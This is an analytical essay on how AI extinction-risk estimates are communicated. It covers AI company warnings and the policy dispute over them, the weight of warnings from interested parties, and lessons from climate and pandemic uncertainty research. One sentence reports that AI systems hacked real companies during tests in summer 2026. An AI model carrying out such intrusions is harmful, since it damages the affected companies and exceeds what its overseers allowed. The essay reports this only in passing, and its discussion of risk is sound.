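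AI warnings have been slow to change policy so far. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development, and the four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were no new laws eleven weeks after the call. In the pandemic, by comparison, Britain went into lockdown a week after Report 9.

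Warnings about AI can also increase the danger. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said the company was racing towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, because it feared others would build it less responsibly. If several companies reason this way, a higher p(doom) makes each more determined to be first.

### Warnings from the people who build AI

Most climate and epidemic figures come from universities and public research institutes. Their researchers have interests, such as funding, reputation and good relations with the ministers they advise, but they don't sell what causes the risks they estimate. Independent groups run most of the large AI surveys, but many of the AI figures that attracted attention in 2026 came from people who build the systems.

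On 9 September Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI follow human goals and values, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He had already said the risk from existing models was low. Surveys had produced similar probabilities for years, although usually for longer periods. Hubinger's figure probably caused more alarm because Coxon had just resigned and AI systems had hacked real companies during tests that summer.

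Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger's figure applied "without proper safeguards", but the post she quoted contains no such condition. That condition could make the figure an advertisement for Anthropic's safeguards, whereas the figure Hubinger gave already accounts for whatever protection he expects Anthropic and others to provide. He added that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", which is unlikely to help promote it.

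In November, Amodei went further on policy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He wants Congress to require risk assessments and independent audits, place evaluators inside AI companies, and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He also wants the government to be able to block training or releases.

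David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Sacks argued that audits and similar requirements are fixed costs that only large companies can afford. A $10 million annual audit would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, but half the revenue of one that earns $20 million.

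This objection is about who would pay for the rules, but a rule that favours large companies can still be necessary. The objection's strength depends on which companies the law covers. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals are for companies that build the most advanced models. Congress could therefore exempt most start-ups. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify, and an exemption would leave those models outside the law.

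Sacks also thinks the fears are overblown. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him saying "this is becoming a panic". According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he wants companies to be liable for the harm their products cause instead of needing government approval. Liability could discourage many smaller harms, but it can't compensate anyone for extinction, and a company that expects to be bankrupt or gone after a catastrophe has less reason to fear a lawsuit.

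### Two readings of a company's warning

Sceptics think commercial interest inflates the warnings. Saying that a product could take over the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may impress investors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and claiming a potential market of $30 trillion while Amodei called for a slowdown. Anthropic was also ahead of its rivals, and a company in front has more to gain from a slower race. Some of Trump's critics share this suspicion with his supporters. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026), Noah criticises Trump for rejecting regulation but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

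Others think these warnings deserve extra weight because companies usually play down the dangers of what they sell. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January Amodei named AI companies themselves as a source of risk. People inside the companies have also seen unreleased models.

These readings amount to different guesses about how often AI companies' staff would warn the public if the danger were small. Imagine a reader who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI is very dangerous and an 80 percent chance that it isn't. Suppose staff would issue a warning 80 percent of the time if it were very dangerous, and 40 percent of the time if it weren't, because warnings attract attention. After hearing a warning, the reader should raise the 20 percent to

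(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 33%

If staff would raise a false alarm only 10 percent of the time, because warnings are bad for business, the answer is 67 percent. A warning from someone with a stake in the matter is therefore weaker evidence, but it is still evidence. False alarms also include honest mistakes, so Hubinger and Amodei could be sincere and still be wrong.

Several kinds of evidence could help to separate the two readings.

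| Evidence | If interest inflates the warnings | If the warnings are sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates from staff who leave and sell their shares | Fall after they leave | Stay about the same |
| What staff say in private | Less alarming than in public | At least as alarming |
| Rules the company supports | Mostly burden its rivals | Burden the company itself |
| Voluntary precautions | Cheap | Expensive |

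The evidence so far favours sincerity, at least at Anthropic. Coxon kept warning after he resigned, and said that many executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in the press. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), by StanislavKrym, quotes an essay in which Amodei says Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the delay could use up much of a lead. But the account of the delay is the company's own, and outsiders can't easily check whether the model would otherwise have been ready to train.

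The warnings haven't brought the companies much political advantage either. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and increasingly saw them as a political liability. This suggests that the warnings aren't effective lobbying, though the companies may still have intended them as lobbying.

People without an AI product to sell are often more worried than Amodei. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Amodei opposes a pause and believes developers can build AI safely. Commercial interest may therefore push a company's risk estimate towards the middle, high enough to justify special rules but low enough to justify continuing to build. Outside forecasters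 have incentives too, since alarming forecasts bring them readers and donors.

Asking the same people repeatedly as they change jobs could help show whether employers influence their estimates. Comparing the average estimates of company staff and academics would be less informative, because people who fear AI may join Anthropic for that reason. Anthropic's share sale could provide another test, because investors can sue a company that misleads them about its risks. Alarming language in the sale documents would prove little, since lawyers list even unlikely dangers. But if the documents described extinction as a remote risk while the company's senior researchers put its probability above 10 percent, investors and the public would have good reason to ask which statement the company believed.

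## Which lessons from climate and pandemics hold for AI figures

Climate scientists and epidemiologists have long published frightening numbers, and their mistakes have led to much advice on how to do it. That advice works for AI figures only if the conditions that made it work elsewhere also hold for AI. Most advice about how to present a figure still applies, often with changes. Habits that rely on experts agreeing, or on having plenty of time, are misleading when applied to AI figures.

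### What stating uncertainty does to trust

Much of the useful advice amounts to publishing more of the uncertainty, which could backfire if it made people distrust the numbers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it does, in four online experiments with 4,249 people and another on the BBC News website with 1,531.

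In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or past global warming. For unemployment, one group saw only the estimate of 1,484,000 people. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that the estimate was somewhat uncertain and could be a little higher or lower. Everyone then rated the number and the people who had reported it. The scores below are averages over all three topics, and higher scores mean more trust.

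| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| The number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The number and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The number and a warning in words | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no statistically significant difference to either kind of trust. The warning in words lowered both, but in a second experiment it lowered only trust in the number. Halving or doubling the width of the range hardly changed how uncertain people thought the number was. But the original unemployment range extended only 5 percent either side of the estimate. Some answers to the AI extinction question were 14 times the median or more, and people may react differently to a range that wide.

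Later studies found slightly larger negative effects. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues tested COVID-19 statistics on 10,519 people in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023) and found that a range may slightly lower trust in the number but not in its source. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* reports a Norwegian trial in which a margin of error, combined with plain language, made health information seem less trustworthy. In a parallel American trial, the effect was much smaller and not statistically significant. Participants who read about the uncertainty were also less willing to wear glasses as protection against COVID-19. Stating uncertainty can therefore make a warning less persuasive even when people still trust its source.

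All these experiments used facts about the past or present, or the results of a trial. Van der Bles and colleagues note that people treat uncertainty about the future differently and generally dislike that uncertainty when they have to make a decision.

Two studies tested AI figures. One of them, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, describes an informal poll of Americans. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI causes extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. According to a reader's comment, it gave 5 percent as an example of an expert estimate. The median participant had started at 11 percent, so the experts' figure may have sounded reassuring. The poll is weak evidence, because participants rated a dummy argument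 about AI and music production the third most compelling.

The other study tested the effect of giving people dates. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of 2,440 American adults that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave others no date. The dates barely affected support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income. Only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about losing jobs, perhaps because it seemed more believable.

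Neither study compared an AI figure on its own with one that kept its range and conditions. The research gives AI forecasters no good reason to hide a range, but it doesn't show that a very wide one is harmless. A well-presented figure also won't necessarily move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people.

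### Conditions, ranges and confidence

Epidemiologists can publish the conditions behind a projection because they choose them before they run the model. Most people who give a p(doom) haven't fixed any assumptions. The advice to publish conditions still applies to AI figures, but whoever asks the question has to set the conditions first. Sarma and colleagues recommend this because hearing that an event has a 20 percent chance doesn't help an official judge whether a policy would make it less likely. They want forecasters to estimate how the chance changes under different policies and levels of investment.

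Writers then have to report the condition along with the figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that used the extinction question from the AI Impacts survey but added the word "unimpeded" in brackets, presumably so that people would imagine nobody slowing AI down. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, which may explain much of the gap, and nobody can tell how much the extra word contributed. A headline that compared only the two medians would leave out both the self-selected audience and the changed wording.

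AI figures should also be published with their range, but an AI range means something different from a climate range. The IPCC's range of 2°C to 5°C for climate sensitivity is a joint judgement of where the true value very probably lies. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90 percent of AI researchers' answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. This range shows how much the researchers disagree. It doesn't mean that anyone thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the true risk lies within it. Writers should therefore call it a spread of opinions and say who holds which.

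The second part matters because opinions differ between groups. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were the least worried about a catastrophe. Grace and colleagues similarly found higher estimates among researchers who had thought more about AI risks. Learning more may make people worried, or worried people may be more likely to study the subject. Either way, a survey's median depends partly on how many of each kind of expert took part.

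Reporting disagreement probably reduces trust more than reporting a range does. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025), a review for health communicators, describes a study in which people trusted scientists less after reading conflicting messages about whether red meat causes cancer. The effect was stronger when researchers disagreed or their evidence conflicted than when one source changed its advice. Concealing the disagreement about AI would be dishonest, but a government could say what it is doing in response. In a Canadian experiment on a fictitious micro-organism in tap water, among people who had read that experts disagreed, trust in the government was marginally higher if it called the organism a potential risk and recommended precautions.

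The IPCC's practice of stating confidence separately from likelihood applies to AI figures without changes. It requires only that somebody can grade the evidence, even if the grade is low. Lempert and colleagues explain that low confidence in a finding doesn't imply high confidence in the opposite. An extinction risk of "5 percent, with very low confidence" would therefore mean that new evidence could easily move the number up or down, not that the danger is probably smaller. Under the IPCC's guidance, scientists usually wouldn't publish such a number at all. But for sea level, IPCC scientists printed low-confidence projections of ice loss beside the better-supported ones, so that planners wouldn't overlook a severe possibility. AI forecasters could do the same.

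A likelihood word needs a number beside it. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a review of how doctors and patients learn about medicines, concludes that people interpret probability words more consistently when numbers accompany them, though numbers don't remove every misunderstanding. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. They would use that description only for a number about a thousand times lower.

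### High-end cases, revisions and thresholds

The climate lesson not to present a high-end case as the expected one also holds for AI, but writers have to supply the comparison themselves. Many climate researchers presented RCP8.5, the worst case, as business as usual, but they had lower scenarios to compare it with. AI forecasters have no agreed middle case, so the earliest possible date for superintelligence often appears in a headline without any other date for comparison. Writers can add the forecaster's median date and the medians of other groups.

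Planners shouldn't discard the early dates, since several AI milestones arrived in 2026 sooner than most forecasters expected. Sarma and colleagues warn against planning only for comfortable futures and argue that preparations for a hard scenario often work in an easier one too. An early date can justify a contingency plan even if most experts expect a later date.

The advice to announce when and why a figure is withdrawn works if somebody is responsible for the figure, as is the case with timeline models. By late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had publicly moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030, and in 2026 he moved it earlier again. Sarma and colleagues call such revisions healthy. Forecasters can also prepare readers for them. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment in which people read about the effectiveness of a COVID-19 vaccine and later learned that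 it worked less well than stated. Their trust in the government's representative fell less if the original message had admitted uncertainty. Another study found that people judged experts less harshly for changing their COVID-19 advice if they had read beforehand that such changes are a normal part of scientific progress. Timelines can change within months, so forecasters have even more reason to warn readers about revisions when they first publish a date.

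The lesson applies less well to surveys. Grace and colleagues have no reason to withdraw the 5 percent figure, because it is still a correct report of what researchers answered in October 2023. Researchers' views can change, so anyone who quotes the figure should include the date.

Climate campaigners also learned not to present a threshold as the point where disaster begins. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes how campaigners who had presented the 1.5°C limit this way suddenly had to explain why it was still worth acting when 2024 became the first full year above it. Their new message, that every fraction of a degree matters, fits the science because much of the damage grows gradually with temperature. An AGI date is similar in that AI's abilities develop unevenly, and no single day will separate safe systems from dangerous ones. But some researchers expect progress to accelerate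 sharply once AI can do most AI research. Writers therefore shouldn't present an AGI date as the point where disaster begins, but they also can't promise that the risk will grow gradually.

The IPCC's sea-level projections suggest a better format for AI timelines. They give both the expected rise by a certain year and the range of years in which the sea might reach a given height. AI forecasters could likewise publish a range of dates for each of several abilities, such as completing a month-long software project or running experiments without supervision. Readers would then see a series of changes to prepare for rather than a single deadline.

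### Consensus and averages

Climate campaigners often say that 97 percent of scientists agree. Those scientists agree that people are warming the planet, which an enormous amount of evidence supports, but not necessarily on how much warming to expect. AI researchers have no comparable agreement on the size of the risk from AI, so citing a scientific consensus on it would mislead. When Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers, between 41 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, while many others gave almost none.

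Even a real consensus persuades only some people. Gretton and Mastroianni cite a study of environmental policy in which greater expert agreement raised support among people who trusted scientists and lowered it among those who didn't, perhaps because it looked like collusion. Someone who wants to cite agreement on AI can accurately say that 70 percent of respondents in the 2023 survey thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, which they could agree on without giving similar probabilities.

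The average of many opinions can look like a consensus too. In the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, the combined projection was better calibrated than the typical single model, partly because the models made different errors. Averaging cancels errors that people make independently but preserves any bias they share. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, then n opinions are worth only as much as

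n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Nobody knows the correlation for AI researchers, but suppose it is 0.2. The 1,321 answers behind the 5 percent would then be worth about five independent opinions, and surveying a million more researchers would hardly help. Shared errors are plausible because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, many people enter AI research because they already believe AI can change the world, and colleagues then reinforce the belief. The same formula would apply to climate models that share computer code, but scientists can compare those models with measured warming and find some of the common errors.

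Treating an average of opinions like an average of independent models is misleading, because the opinions may share a source. In November 2026, Kauk put the survey's extinction question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their average answer was 10.2 percent, and their answers varied only a fifth as much as the researchers' did. If the models were independent experts, their average would have a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. But 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models probably repeat an average of what people have written. Someone who reads that experts are worried and then asks several chatbots may get the same opinions again and mistake them for confirmation.

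### Waiting, quiet periods and slow assessments

Waiting for better models to narrow the range worked badly for climate policy, because emissions continued for decades while the range for climate sensitivity stayed the same. Waiting made more sense for the COVID-19 fatality rate, which researchers measured within months, but governments still had to act before then. Some of the uncertainty about AI may last until the predicted events either happen or don't, and Sarma and colleagues conclude that waiting for consensus isn't viable.

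Acting early has drawbacks as well. It can lead to rules that small companies can't afford, limits on defensive uses of AI, and research that nobody ever starts. But there are options between doing everything now and doing nothing. Lempert and colleagues describe a method that flood planners use in New Zealand and the Netherlands. Planners work out how much sea-level rise would make a measure fail, such as 30 centimetres or a metre. They then estimate how soon the sea might reach that level and start the next measure early enough to finish it in time. They can do this without agreeing on the most likely sea level in 2100.

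A quiet period is informative if the danger should have appeared by then. Ferguson and colleagues expected an unchecked epidemic to peak after about three months. If nobody had reacted and no wave had come by summer, they would clearly have been wrong. An AI risk figure gives no such deadline. Suppose somebody puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 10 percent and spreads the danger evenly over the 74 years from 2027. The yearly chance is then

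1 − 0.9^(1/74) ≈ 0.14%

Even if this person were right, five years without a catastrophe would be more than 99 percent likely. If the danger begins only when AI becomes more capable, quiet years before then are even weaker evidence against it. A quiet period therefore doesn't prove that a p(doom) estimate was a false alarm, although it can refute a prediction that something will happen by a particular year.

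Some climate campaigners expected a big enough disaster to force governments to act. *Notes from the other existential risk* observes that Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 produced no response in proportion to the problem. People who expect an AI accident to settle the argument may also be disappointed.

Assessments published several years apart suit climate sensitivity because the estimates change slowly. AI figures change so quickly that such assessments would mislead anyone relying on them. Sarma and colleagues think even annual reports would be too slow if AI begins to transform society in the late 2020s. They suggest following several indicators continuously, as financial analysts do, and watching for sudden jumps as well as steady trends.

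### Acting without an agreed probability

The RAND review proposes using forecasts without settling on one. Military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AGI similarly. Officials would choose scenarios that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for, including some in which AGI arrives soon. They would then look for investments that would be useful whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as government expertise, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination.

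Other measures would depend on what happens. Security rules should take effect as soon as tests reveal a dangerous ability, before a company releases the system. Help for workers can start once job losses are measured, though governments need to build the programmes beforehand. Sarma and colleagues also propose triggers for reconsidering a plan, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research. But they advise against making the response automatic, because the significance of a threshold is hard to judge in advance. This keeps a badly chosen test from leading automatically to a bad law, but it also lets officials ignore the trigger. Sarma and colleagues note that AI has already passed professional exams and other remarkable milestones without much change in policy.

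Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the numbers much more, though some of their advice is similar. They want governments to respond faster to new evidence and to adopt policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. But they reject restrictions on AI development.

Defenders of explicit probabilities want the guesses behind a policy stated as numbers, so that others can see when somebody's view changes and whether the policy depends on it. Suppose a policy costs $100 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that costs $100 trillion. It is worth its cost if the probability of the catastrophe is at least

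$100 billion ÷ (0.1 × $100 trillion) = 1%

Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent should support the policy, and someone who puts it at 0.1 percent should oppose it. But if a programme to test AI systems found enough ordinary faults to pay for itself, it would be worthwhile whatever the risk, so both could support it while still disagreeing about the probability.

Better measurement of what AI does in practice is such a policy under all three approaches. Sarma and colleagues want independent organisations to track AI's performance on real tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor want researchers to study how people's work changes when they use AI, even though this costs more than giving AI systems exams. People who publish probabilities need the same measurements to find out whose forecasts are accurate.

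The agreement covers only part of what governments might have to do. A policy that helps at every level of risk may be much too weak if the risk is high, and Sarma and colleagues admit that many of their preparations wouldn't be ready in time if AGI arrived within a few years. Governments considering an expensive or restrictive measure, such as a long pause, still have to judge how large the danger is. Stating that judgement as a number at least lets others challenge it.

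### One headline rewritten

The headline "Experts say 5 percent chance of extinction" is short and easy to remember, but it leaves out almost everything a reader needs to interpret it. A news site could instead print a longer headline with a short summary below it.

In an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, 1,321 AI researchers estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. The question had no deadline and didn't specify what to assume about regulation or safety work.

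"AI researchers" is more accurate than "experts", because the respondents had published at leading AI venues and, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, had no known special skill at forecasting. Naming the survey also keeps readers from confusing its figure with others. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that users of the forecasting platform Metaculus also gave 5 percent in March 2026, but for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from any cause, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points.

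A longer summary could add that only 15 percent of the researchers contacted took part in the survey. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that this had distorted the results and found none large enough to matter much, but they couldn't check the views of those who didn't reply.

Some information is missing because the survey never collected it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it. He objected that the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction, what the AI would be able to do, or when. The rewritten headline can mention these gaps, but no rewording can supply the missing details or show how the same researchers would answer now, after three years of rapid progress.

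It also cannot show how much the answer depends on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million. People gave much lower numbers when they were first shown the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to probabilities and may be less easily swayed, but nobody has run the same test on them.

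To learn how much a policy would reduce the risk, a government would need someone to ask the researchers again, with a deadline and at least two sets of rules to compare.
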